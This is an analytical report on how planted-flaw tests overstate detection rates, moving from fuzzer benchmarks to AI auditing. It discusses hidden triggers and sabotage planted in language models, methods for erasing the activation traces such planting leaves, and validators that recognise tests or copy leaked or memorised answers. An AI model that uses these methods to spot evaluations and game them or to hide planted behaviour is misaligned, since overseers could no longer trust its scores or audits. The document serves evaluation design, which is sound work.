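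In one experiment, the fuzzer AFL used a dictionary of constants extracted automatically from each program. It found 655 of 861 injected bugs in 24 hours, compared with 15 without the dictionary. The magic values that triggered the bugs could be read from the program, so a fuzzer with a dictionary could try them all. Replacing the bugs each month cannot defeat this method, because a new dictionary can be extracted from each new program.

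The designers had also tried to make the triggers harder to satisfy. In some of the newer bugs, three values from the input must satisfy an equation such as $xy - z = C$, where $C$ is a constant. But several fuzzers set $x$ and $y$ to zero, which leaves $-z = C$, no harder to solve than the original problem. These bugs did slow AFL, which needed about three days to find one that Angora found in under two minutes.

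The newer Rode0day bugs were only somewhat harder overall. Fuzzers typically needed about a minute for the easier LAVA-M bugs, four minutes for the easier Rode0day bugs and three hours for the harder ones. Bundt and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using LAVA-M and the easier Rode0day programs to compare fuzzers.

### What made the injected bugs different

The programs that Bundt and colleagues tested also contained at least 50 real, publicly reported bugs. The fuzzers found 3,421 injected bugs and none of the real ones.

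That zero overstates the difference. Most of the real bugs corrupt memory without causing an immediate crash, and the experiments did not use the standard tool that would have revealed them. The experiments also could not trigger the 17 real bugs in `tcpdump`, a program for inspecting network traffic, because nobody had switched on the command-line options those bugs require. In another experiment, improved versions of AFL++ and honggfuzz occasionally found three of the four real bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types.

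A better measure is how far a bug lies from the code that fuzzers reach easily. Bundt and colleagues defined a main path as the steps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from it, because LAVA can add bugs only along a path that an ordinary input has already taken. By contrast, two real bugs in `file` that the fuzzers could have detected lay at least two functions away from the main path. In the database program SQLite, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the blocks that run when someone triggers its known bugs.

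Some of this gap exists because developers had fuzzed `file` for years and fixed the bugs they found, leaving the ones that fuzzers tend to miss. The comparison therefore shows that injected bugs are easier to find than the remaining real bugs, which are the ones a client still needs found.

Geng and colleagues compared the triggers of 2,669 artificial bugs and 80 real vulnerabilities, all of which corrupt memory. The artificial bugs came from LAVA-M, Rode0day and the Cyber Grand Challenge, a US government contest for which security experts wrote small flawed programs by hand.

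| Feature | LAVA-M | Rode0day | Cyber Grand Challenge | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic value is a 32-bit signed integer | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Magic value is a single character | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Program transforms the input on the way to the bug | 0% | 8% | 40% | 61.8% |

The bugs that experts wrote resemble real ones much more closely, although the surrounding programs are simpler than real software. Real bugs also tend to depend on what the program has done before, such as releasing memory that it later tries to use, whereas a LAVA bug triggers as soon as the number matches.

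Geng and colleagues then rewrote the bugs in one LAVA-M program and ran AFL on each version five times, for five hours each time. AFL found far more bugs when they changed the magic values to a realistic mix, with many single characters. It found none when they instead made the program transform the input first. The version with both changes was the most realistic, and AFL still did significantly better on it than on the original.

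LAVA-M's bugs were therefore harder than realistic ones for AFL without a dictionary, but easier for fuzzers that could handle magic values. AFL and AFL++ scored so far apart on `who`, despite similar results on real bugs, because the `who` score depends almost entirely on that one ability, while finding real bugs requires many.

### Thousands of small changes, or real bugs put back

Designers could respond by planting far more kinds of bug, as Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*. They made small changes to programs' code, called mutations, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to". Applying 31 kinds of mutation wherever each one fitted in seven test subjects drawn from real software gave 141,278 mutations. A fuzzer counted as finding a mutation if one of its inputs made the altered program fail but not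 the original. To save time, they tested many mutations together when no known input reached more than one of them.

The best fuzzer, AFL++, found 8.8% of the mutations, so the test is far from saturation, where every good tool scores close to 100%. AFL found 8.4%, and this small gap is consistent with the results from Magma but not with those from LAVA-M.

Görz and colleagues also argue that tools cannot overfit to mutations, because the mutations are so numerous, varied and spread throughout the code. They found that 71 of 100 recent vulnerabilities could each be reintroduced by one of their mutations, though in some cases the mutation would also break other functions. This shows that the test includes flaws like most real ones, but not that it includes them in realistic proportions, as it would need to for the test score to equal the real detection rate. The resistance to overfitting was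 also still a prediction, because no one had yet spent years tuning fuzzers to those 31 kinds of change, as developers had done with LAVA-M.

Magma takes the opposite approach, using a small number of real bugs. Hazimeh and colleagues acknowledge that developers can overfit to any fixed set, and they plan to keep adding bugs and updating the programs. Adding bugs by hand is feasible, since two undergraduates with no security experience added more than 60 in a semester. Görz and colleagues object that past bugs favor tools that are good at finding past problems, and that the set can include only bugs that someone can put back into the programs. Published bugs may also be in an AI validator's training data.

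Even when a bug is real, the code added to track it after reinsertion can help a fuzzer find it. Magma adds a check beside each bug to record whether a fuzzer has triggered it. If the check were an ordinary "if" statement, a fuzzer that looks for new branches in the code could detect it and search for an input that satisfies it. Hazimeh and colleagues wrote the checks without branches to prevent this.

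### From crashes to flaws in AI systems

The closest AI counterpart to a LAVA bug is a hidden trigger, where a model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. The experience with Rode0day applies almost directly to such flaws. If testers always plant triggers by the same method, validators can develop a shortcut that fits the method and still works when the phrase changes. AuditBench's text-completion tool, which does well on models trained with documents, may be an early example of such a shortcut.

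Testers can also copy the check that exposed overfitting to LAVA-M, which *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* calls the most prominent case of overfitting. The paper recommends that when a tool scores unusually well, testers also run it on a different and sufficiently diverse test set. For AI validators, this means planting flaws by at least two unrelated methods and checking whether the same validators score best on both sets. Real past flaws would make the best second set, but AI testers have far fewer of them than the 118 in Magma.

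Other parts of the software record depend on bugs causing crashes. Anyone can rerun an input to check whether it crashes the program, so a fuzzer's false alarms are easy to count. A model that flatters its users has no single triggering input, and judges may disagree about how much flattery is a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues doubted that LAVA could ever inject logic errors, where a program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. Many AI flaws are like this. Fuzzers are poor at finding such errors even when testers can plant them. Of 100 missed mutations that Görz and colleagues examined by hand, 84 changed what the program did but were unlikely to make it crash.

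The lack of a clear trigger removes the easiest shortcut, because there is no magic value for the validator to read out of the system. But it also makes each test slower to run and judge, so testers have dozens of flawed models where fuzzing researchers had thousands of bugs. A shift in a validator's skills is harder to detect in so small a sample. Fuzzing researchers also published their methods, including the compilation step that NEUZZ's developers added for LAVA-M. A firm competing for audit contracts doesn't usually publish its methods, and its clients may see only the score.

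## How validators recognize a planted flaw as a test

A validator that recognizes a test can treat it differently from its other jobs, whereas a fuzzer runs the same way whether or not someone has injected bugs into a program. If a validator does treat tests differently, its catch rate is a poor guide to the work its clients get, even if the planted flaws are completely realistic and come in the right proportions.

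### Why realistic flaws are not enough

The formulas for the test score and the real detection rate both use $d_k$, the chance of finding a flaw of family $k$. This assumes that the validator searches equally hard in tests and in real jobs.

Suppose instead that a firm finds 90% of flaws when it audits a system thoroughly and 40% when it audits quickly, and that it is thorough only when it suspects a test. Let $r$ be the share of tests that it suspects, and $f$ the share of real jobs that it wrongly suspects. Then

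$$\text{test score} - \text{real detection rate} = (r - f)(0.90 - 0.40)$$

If the firm suspects 80% of tests and 10% of real jobs, it scores 80% on the tests but finds only 45% of its clients' flaws. If it can't tell tests from real jobs, it suspects both at the same rate and this gap disappears, however suspicious it is. A gap can appear even if the firm is honest, because staff who know that a licence depends on a job will probably take more care over it.

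A validator can also look for signs that something was planted and report whatever they point to, without identifying the harm it causes. This skill doesn't help a client whose system has a flaw that nobody planted. The validator may not notice that it is relying on such signs, for example if it adopted a tool because the tool did well on planted flaws.

### Marks left in a model's activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for traces that planting a flaw leaves in a model. They examined 33 purpose-trained models built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six concealed a secret word in a guessing game. The remaining model had developed a preference for cats after training only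 on number sequences.

Minder and colleagues compared activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, before and after the training. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the training and recorded the activations $h$ at the middle layer for the first five tokens (words or parts of words). For each position $j$ they averaged the difference over the $N$ passages:

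$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

This average revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers translated it into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject, depending on the model and the kind of training. They also added a multiple of the average to a model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about cat coffee.

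An AI agent running on GPT-5 then used these results to infer what each model had been trained to do. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Models with a grade of 2 or more (broad aim) | Models with a grade of 4 or more (details) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
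| Up to 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

With activation differences, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim and, Minder and colleagues estimate, over 30 times better at identifying the details. But it often found the insertion while missing most of the harm. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent earned a 2 for naming the subject and had to identify specific false claims, such as a wrong oven temperature, to score higher. It scored at least 2 but less than 4 on about 60% of the models, and a lenient referee would count those answers as detections.

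Ordinary training leaves a much weaker trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, and a partial trace in models adapted to a particular field. A strong trace is therefore a reason to suspect a test. To detect it, a validator needs the model's activations and an earlier version of the model for comparison, though not necessarily the version the designers started from. In a check on models with false beliefs, the agent did about as well using the raw model from before chat training as the comparison.

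### Removing the marks

Minder and colleagues think the marks come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values. All three models they tried then predicted the training documents worse, and two predicted ordinary text better.

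This suggests mixing unrelated text into the training as a remedy. Adding 4,000 ordinary web passages to 40,000 documents containing false facts weakened the marks considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In one of the three models, however, the smallest amount of unrelated text removed the marks but also made the model learn the false facts less firmly. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without undermining the planted behaviour, and they acknowledge that other marks may remain.

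Wang and colleagues found one such mark after mixing in chat data. They gave school mathematics problems to the original model and to their medical models, which each had a planted bias about patients' gender, age or race. A second language model then guessed which model had written each solution. In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made the planted model easier to identify. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the planted model's solutions used bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. The planted models' activations had hardly any marks to begin with, so mixing made the models easier to identify without any benefit. Minder and colleagues used plain web text, which may not have the same effect on style.

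Wang and colleagues prefer to average the planted model's weights $W$ with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

In one model with an age bias, the bias appeared as often at $q = 0.8$ as in the full planted model, but it became too rare at 0.6 and below. As $q$ fell, the model recovered most of its lost medical accuracy, and its reasoning became indistinguishable from the original model's. Averaging gave the best overall results for all three biases.

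Designers have seldom checked for marks. Of 11 earlier works Wang and colleagues reviewed, they credit one with a full check of activations and another with a full check of written reasoning. They credit neither *AuditBench* nor the study by Marks and colleagues with either. A check also covers only the marks someone has thought to measure, and pressure to raise its score could lead a validator to look for new ones.

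### Clean controls with the same training

If the clean models in a test have had no further training, only the flawed ones carry marks of it, and a validator can tell them apart without understanding the flaws. Designers can avoid this by giving the clean models the same kind of training without the flaw. For example, if a flawed model was trained on 40,000 documents with false claims about baking, the clean one could be a copy of the same starting model trained on 40,000 documents with true claims about baking, in the same style. Activation differences would then point to baking in both models, and the validator would have to work out which one gives bad instructions.

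*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses such pairs to measure how much a small language model gains from seeing test questions during training. Each of five runs with inserted questions has a clean twin that matches it in starting model, background text, order, number of steps and optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. The measured effect is

$$D = (\text{seen} - \text{withheld})_{\text{inserted}} - (\text{seen} - \text{withheld})_{\text{clean}}$$

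where "seen" and "withheld" are the model's results on questions that the designers inserted and on questions that they kept back. The clean twin has seen neither set, so subtracting its gap removes any difference in difficulty between the two.

A tester could score validators similarly, by subtracting the rate at which they report the planted flaw in the clean twins from the rate at which they report it in the flawed versions. A validator that wrote "something to do with baking" every time would score zero.

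Matched controls require a second training run for each flaw, and they don't stop a validator from working harder on tests. The flawed model and its control both carry marks of narrow training that most clients' systems lack, so the validator can still tell that it is being tested. It would help only if the marks were weaker or if regular clients' models had also had narrow training.

### Planted cases that come round again

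Validators can recognize even an unmarked planted case if testers use it too often. Companies that pay crowd workers to label text or images online have this problem. They check the work by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. An expert has to write each one, so the stock stays small and the same questions recur.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, showed how workers could exploit the repetition of planted questions. A browser add-on turns each question into a fingerprint, a short code that is similar for similar texts, and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often each fingerprint appears. An ordinary question goes to a fixed number of workers, typically three, but a planted one goes to many more, so the counts form two clusters. The server uses these clusters to estimate the probability that a question is planted. Workers don't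 share answers, and small changes in wording don't hide a planted question.

Checco and colleagues put the chance of recognizing a planted question above 99.9% once 50 workers have joined, for a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 planted ones. That looks too high. Under the settings they list, a worker who completes one page after the entry quiz sees 11 of the 100 planted questions, and a question counts as recognized after more than three sightings. With 50 such workers, the chance is about 80%, which would still be enough to undermine the test.

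In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), Checco, Bates and Demartini simulated the scheme using records from two jobs classifying sentences from political texts. They assumed that every worker used the add-on, answered the flagged questions normally and ignored the rest. In the first job, workers finished in a fifth of the original time if planted questions were scarce or few people answered each ordinary question. In the second, which had 13,371 questions, they saved about half their time. In both jobs, their average accuracy stayed above the 70% needed to avoid rejection. If only one worker in ten had joined the scheme, the time saved would have been negligible.

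Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues asked 244 workers from 46 countries whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One of the five questions on each page was planted. The first group of workers had no add-on, the second had one that flagged every planted question, and the last had an unreliable one that missed a third of the planted questions and flagged another third with low confidence.

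Workers with perfect flags spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without the add-on, and they took about as long. After the first three pages, during which they were still learning to trust the flags, they answered 92% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 64% for those without flags. Checco and colleagues suggest that the flags relieved the stress of hidden monitoring. The unreliable add-on made no measurable difference.

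So recognizing a test doesn't always lead to neglect. But these workers knew they were in an experiment, and each saw only a few pages. An audit firm on a fixed fee profits from every hour it saves on a real job, so it may behave more like the simulated workers, though no study has tested this.

Checco and colleagues also looked at countermeasures. Always showing the planted question that workers had seen least made no significant difference in the simulation. Having more people answer each ordinary question raised the cost and helped little. Employers could look for workers who rush through ordinary questions, but cheats can hide their speed by doing several tasks at once, and the check may catch honest people who work fast. A larger stock of planted questions works better, but they estimate that raising the planted share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Generating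 a new planted question every time would be ideal, but the questions would need careful design to differ enough to have different fingerprints.

### The arithmetic for AI validators

Repetition is an even stronger sign of a test in AI auditing, because ordinary jobs rarely repeat. Suppose testers have 50 planted cases and draw five at random for each engagement. After 20 engagements, each case has appeared twice on average, whereas a real client's system appears once.

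| Engagements on record | Average appearances of each planted case | Chance that a case in the next test has appeared before |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 20 | 2 | 88% |

Validators who pool the records of 20 engagements can expect to recognize four of the five cases in the next test. If the tests drew on a stock of 500 cases, they would expect to recognize about one. They don't need a statistical model, because seeing the same case twice is strong evidence of a test, though not proof, since a client may hire two validators or come back with a system it has barely changed.

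Validators could match cases by comparing the files or, if they can only ask questions, the answers to a fixed list of prompts. They could then look up what the earlier audit found, which would raise the catch rate with no further work. The crowd workers' add-on didn't offer such a lookup. An AI agent that audits for many clients may not need an agreement to pool reports, because its operator can keep all its past reports in one place.

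### Rules for laboratory samples

Medical laboratories face the same temptation. US law requires them to analyse proficiency samples from an outside program that knows the correct results, and a laboratory that keeps failing may have to stop offering the test. The program usually sends samples three times a year, and the laboratory knows they are proficiency samples.

To keep laboratories from taking extra care with proficiency-testing samples, US regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), published online in the eCFR, require regular staff to test them along with patients' specimens, by the usual methods and the usual number of times. The analyst and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that the samples were tested this way. To prevent laboratories from sharing answers, the rules also forbid them to discuss results with each other before the reporting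 deadline, even between separate sites of the same laboratory. A laboratory must not send its samples to another for analysis, and one that does so intentionally can lose its certificate for at least a year.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforces the rules, explains in *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) that a laboratory must never send proficiency testing samples to another laboratory, even if it would routinely send out a patient's specimen for confirmation. The director and the owner can each be barred from running a laboratory for two years. A laboratory that receives another's samples must report them and must not test them.

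The duty to treat test samples like patient specimens can conflict with the ban on sharing. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) warns that large hospital networks can break the rules by handling a test sample exactly as they would a patient's specimen, and that an information system used across the network adds to the risk of accidental sharing.

ISO/IEC 17043 (2023), the international standard for organizations that run proficiency tests, requires a written plan that includes arrangements to prevent collusion between participants and procedures to follow if the organizer suspects it. The standard leaves the choice of arrangements to the organizer. It also requires a policy on releasing the correct values, so that nobody gains from seeing them early.

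It is hard to know how well such rules work. In *Collusion and Falsification in PT*, a talk on proficiency testing, Whetton (2023) reports views ranging from "no evidence" of collusion to concern serious enough to prompt new safeguards. Matching results are weak evidence of collusion in a large scheme, because many laboratories will get the same value honestly.

Whetton recommends that organizers make copying fail by preparing several samples that look alike and giving different ones to different laboratories. In his example, the correct readings are about 0.51, 0.66 and 0.79, so a laboratory that copies from another with a different sample reports a value that is plainly wrong. AI testers could do the same with similar models that carry different flaws. For example, one model could carry the gender bias from Wang and colleagues' medical examples and another the age bias. A validator that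 recycles an old report may then name the wrong group of patients.

CLIA's laboratory rules ban discussion of test samples only until the reporting deadline, which is enough if the next round uses new samples. Testers who reuse a planted model would have to keep AI validators from discussing it for as long as it remains in use.

### Test models in the training data

An AI agent acting as the validator may have learned about the test beforehand. Researchers often publish their planted models so that others can check and build on the work. Liu and Yang published theirs, and Wang and colleagues released both their models and their training data.

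No published measurement shows that such releases have raised an AI auditor's catch rate, so the risk is inferred from other kinds of test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, warns that tests based on published papers are especially exposed because the papers are very likely in the training data. It also describes agents that find the answers on the live web during a test, which inflates their scores even if nothing leaked beforehand. Methods exist for detecting whether a model has memorized a test, but the survey calls them noisy and contested.

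AuditBench allows ten guesses at only 14 behaviours, so an agent that had memorized the list could name ten at random and score 71%, more than the best of AuditBench's tools achieved. The agent wouldn't have to examine a model or remember which model has which flaw.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) checks where an agent's success comes from by giving it a correct value in some runs and a matched incorrect one in others, then examining whether the score rises only with the correct value. A tester could adapt this by leaving a false description of the planted flaw where the agent might look. An agent that repeats the description is copying instead of examining the model.

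That would catch copying during a test but wouldn't detect what an agent already knows. To measure prior knowledge, a tester could publish half of a set of planted models, keep the other half private, and compare an agent's catch rates on the two halves once the published half has had time to enter training data. An agent trained before publication would be the control, as the clean twins are in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* If the newer agent's advantage on the published half were larger than the older agent's, the difference would estimate how much of the newer agent's score came from publication.

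## Collusion and leaks through shared staff and employers

A test designer may also tell a friend at an audit firm which flaws to expect, or take that knowledge to a job there. Planting flaws in AI systems and finding them require much the same skills, so designers and auditors often come from the same small field and sometimes from the same company.

### Four channels

Links between designers and validators can distort a catch rate in four ways:

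- Someone who knows the test tells the validators in advance what it contains or when it will happen.
- A designer takes a job with a validator and brings confidential knowledge of the tests along.
- Designers and validators have the same employer, which benefits if the validators do well.
- Designers and validators have had the same training, so the designers plant the flaws that the validators would think of looking for.

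Leaking a test is misconduct, and so is using a former employer's secrets. But a shared employer or shared training can inflate the score even if everyone follows the rules.

The damage from a leak depends on what is leaked. If a validator receives a share $\ell$ of the answer key and finds the other planted flaws at its normal rate $d$, it scores $\ell + (1-\ell)d$. For example, a validator that normally finds half of all flaws would score 60% if one in five planted flaws leaked. A leaked test schedule can do more damage. The firm in the earlier example is thorough only when it suspects a test. If it knew every test date, it could score 90% while finding only 40% of its clients' flaws.

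Shared training between a validator and the test's designers can inflate the validator's score even when the answer key stays secret. Suppose 70% of real flaws are of kinds that people with a certain background would think of, and a validator with that background finds 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It detects 59% of real flaws overall, but it scores 80% on the test because designers with the same background never plant the other kinds.

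The best records of leaks come from nuclear security and accounting. A mock attack on a nuclear site is much like a planted-flaw test, since the testers know the attack and the guards have to stop it. Inspections of accounting firms are less similar, because the inspectors look for real faults in finished work.

### Four simulated attacks at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes and dismantles parts of nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards practise against mock attackers in live exercises that cost $50,000 to $85,000 each. To save money, the site simulates attacks on a computer and checks only some of the simulations with live exercises.

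On June 26, 2003, the guards faced four mock attacks. Simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General investigated and reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

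The leak was discovered because someone had predicted that the guards would lose two of the attacks. Without that prediction, four wins would have looked like good security. If the guards had a one-in-ten chance of winning each of those two attacks (an invented figure), they would win both about once in a hundred exercises. AI testers could get a similar prediction by giving the same planted flaws to a comparable validator that has had no contact with the designers. A much higher score from the tested firm would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of a leak, because the firm may be better at finding flaws.

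The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been passing on details of tests since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would choose. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers reportedly told the guards the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of a diversion about three weeks ahead. Some of the alleged cheating required no inside information, such as guards putting batteries in backwards or smearing mud on the sensors of the laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots, and managers swapping in their best-prepared people. The inspectors found the testimony credible but had no documents to support or refute it.

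Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut Services, denied passing on test details. They said that training focused on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a guard could mistake ordinary training for a leak. Their explanation is possible, because specialized training would also leave guards well prepared for the building under attack. Including a few unusual flaws in a test can help distinguish leaks from specialization. A validator with a leaked answer key will find those flaws too, but one that has only specialized will tend to miss them.

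Wackenhut had also helped plan the tests its own guards took, and part of its pay depended on how the government rated its performance. The inspector general recommended that officials reconsider this double role and add barriers to keep advance information from the guards.

### A written test in a patrol car

Nine years later, another test leaked at the same site. After an intrusion in July 2012, a federal inspection team planned to give a written test to a sample of the guards. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the guard official who was escorting him. The team suspended testing and rewrote the questions.

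The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test leaked. The inspection team sent it by encrypted email to "trusted agents", people allowed to see test material, at a federal office and at B&W, the company that ran the site. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, although he was not a trusted agent. He passed it to two officers. One of them commented on the questions, mentioned them at a daily meeting and emailed them to the shift captains as a study aid. From there the test, with answers, spread to lieutenants and ordinary guards.

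The contractor's staff all said they had not meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this, partly because the document was clearly labelled as a test. The officer who emailed it to the captains had also warned that guards should not have the questions in hand during an audit. He later said he had only meant that the material was sensitive.

The inspection team had sent the questions to contractors because federal officials at many sites didn't know enough about guarding to check them. AI testers could face the same problem if the firms being tested employ the people best able to judge whether a planted flaw is realistic. The inspector general thought similar leaks of inspection material might have gone unnoticed at other sites. A B&W official said he had also shared such material with guard managers before a test at another site.

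The inspection team later began sending test material in emails that recipients could not forward, and at least once had it checked in person. The managers of the nuclear weapons complex blamed a contractor official who had abused his position as a trusted agent, but the inspector general thought the underlying problem was that federal officials knew too little to keep the test away from the contractor.

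### KPMG and the lists of planned inspections

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects some of the audits that accounting firms do for public companies, and it keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, the board found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG wanted better results, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the board's team that inspected the firm.

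Sweet brought confidential files with him, according to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order in which KPMG admitted the facts. They included the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing the audits. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. He gave his superiors the list within days, but KPMG had already locked nearly all the relevant audit files, and nobody appears to have changed any in response.

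KPMG also passed the selection criteria to a consultant it had hired to predict the 2016 inspections. Criteria can be more valuable than a list because they remain useful until the regulator changes them. For AI testers, the equivalent would be the designers' habits, such as which flaw families they favour and how they plant the flaws. A designer who changes jobs will remember those habits without copying any files.

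Sweet wanted KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who still worked for the regulator. The SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2019) gives the sequence of events. On May 11, 2015, Sweet told Holder he would give her resume to his boss. The next day he asked her for a confidential document about KPMG's audits, and she sent it. About two weeks later, she told the regulator's ethics staff that she had withdrawn from work on KPMG to seek a job there. She joined KPMG in August.

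The most damaging leak came from Jeffrey Wada, an inspector who had stayed at the regulator. In March 2016, he learned that he had missed a promotion. Later that month he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on them, but the rules gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes for the audit teams to make. A partner hid the reason by telling staff that the work was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

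KPMG's 2016 inspection results improved substantially. The inspectors made no comments about its audits of banks' general allowances for loan losses, an area they had often criticized, and they praised the quality of two of the reviewed audits. One partner involved worried that if the leaks stopped, the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

After KPMG reported the leak, the board inspected ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss allowances at six of them. This comes closer than anything in the Y-12 cases to measuring the effect of a leak, because both rounds of inspections covered the same firm's work on the same subject in the same year. It still wasn't a controlled experiment, since the banks differed and the inspectors may have looked harder the second time. When a validator scores unusually well, a second set of planted flaws can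 expose overfitting, and it could also expose a leak if fewer people know about the second set than the first.

Wada passed on more lists in early 2017. In January, he also sent Holder his resume and wrote that he was trying to sell himself to KPMG. The final list, in February, named 47 audits that were still under way, so KPMG had far more room to improve them. But one KPMG partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her about an inspection. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the regulator before anyone had changed the files.

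The SEC ordered KPMG to pay a $50 million penalty for both the leaks and cheating on internal training exams, so the amount doesn't reflect the leaks alone. Auditors at all levels had shared exam answers, and some had lowered the pass mark so far that they passed with less than 25% correct. The SEC also barred Holder from practising before it as an accountant.

### Mock attackers and guards from the same company

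The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1982. Until 2001, the attackers were police officers or guards, sometimes from the plant under attack. Later trials showed that these teams didn't always attack well enough to make the test credible. The NRC therefore decided that the industry should train a standing force of attackers.

In June 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, chose The Wackenhut Corporation to provide the force. Wackenhut already guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. It also owned the contractor at Y-12, whose guards had seen the simulations a year earlier. Members of Congress and public interest groups protested, and NRC managers wondered whether Wackenhut's attackers would test plants guarded by its competitors more harshly.

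The institute responded with three commitments, which the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) examines:

- The attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the head of the guard business.
- The attackers would come from all nuclear sites, including those guarded by competitors. By the time of the investigation, about a third came from other firms.
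- Nobody would take part in an attack on their home site.

The NRC also chose the targets, approved the attack plans and decided the results. Its contractors followed the attackers during each exercise. Its staff knew how long guards should take to move between posts, so they could detect a leak if a guard reached a position unexpectedly fast.

The inspector general concluded that the institute and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps and that the NRC's observers seemed able to detect irregularities. But nobody could guarantee that the attackers and the guards were completely separate, or be certain that they had not exchanged details of the tests. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The institute could check two of them against the attackers' roster, but it had to take the chief executive's word for the separate reporting line. Even if that line worked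 as promised, the attackers' manager and the head of the guard business both answered to the same chief executive, whose company earned money from attacking and guarding the same plants.

Job changes also weakened the separation. The NRC gave some contractors the schedule of exercises for the next three years, although the inspector general saw no operational need for it. It also gave the institute a six-month schedule, which the institute forwarded to Wackenhut. The institute's project manager for the attackers then left, and so did his replacement, who went to work for a plant operator. In March 2006, the Wackenhut manager responsible for keeping attackers and guards apart moved to another job in the company. The inspector general did not accuse any of them of leaking, but warned that distributing schedules so early gave people time to change jobs while the information was still useful.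 An employee on loan to the institute may have passed an exercise date to their own company.

Investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that the guards knew the attack plans in advance. But three exercises are a small sample, and everyone knew that inspectors were present.

NRC staff recommended an industry force mainly because its members would return to their plants after two or three years and train the guards to resist attacks. The inspector general reports this reason but gives no evidence of how well the arrangement worked. A similar benefit is plausible for AI, because someone who has spent two years hiding flaws in models probably knows a lot about finding them. If a validation firm hires that person, its clients benefit from any general skill the recruit brings, but only the test score improves if the recruit mostly knows how one team of designers works. A tester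 could check by comparing the firm's catch rates before and after the hire, using flaws from designers the recruit has never worked with.

A fully separate supplier might have been hard to find. In 2003, the Department of Energy had offered to provide attackers, but NRC staff left the offer out of the options they gave the commissioners. The inspector general criticized the staff for this omission. The department would probably have hired Wackenhut Services, which guarded no power plants but belonged to the same corporation. When the institute asked for bids, it received only two.

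### Who planted and who audited at Anthropic

In AI, designers and validators have also shared an employer. The clearest example is Treutlein and colleagues' test of Anthropic's pre-release audit on planted saboteurs. Anthropic researchers planted the sabotage, and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Bowman, looked for it. Bowman has a similar role in the company's real pre-release audits and co-wrote the study.

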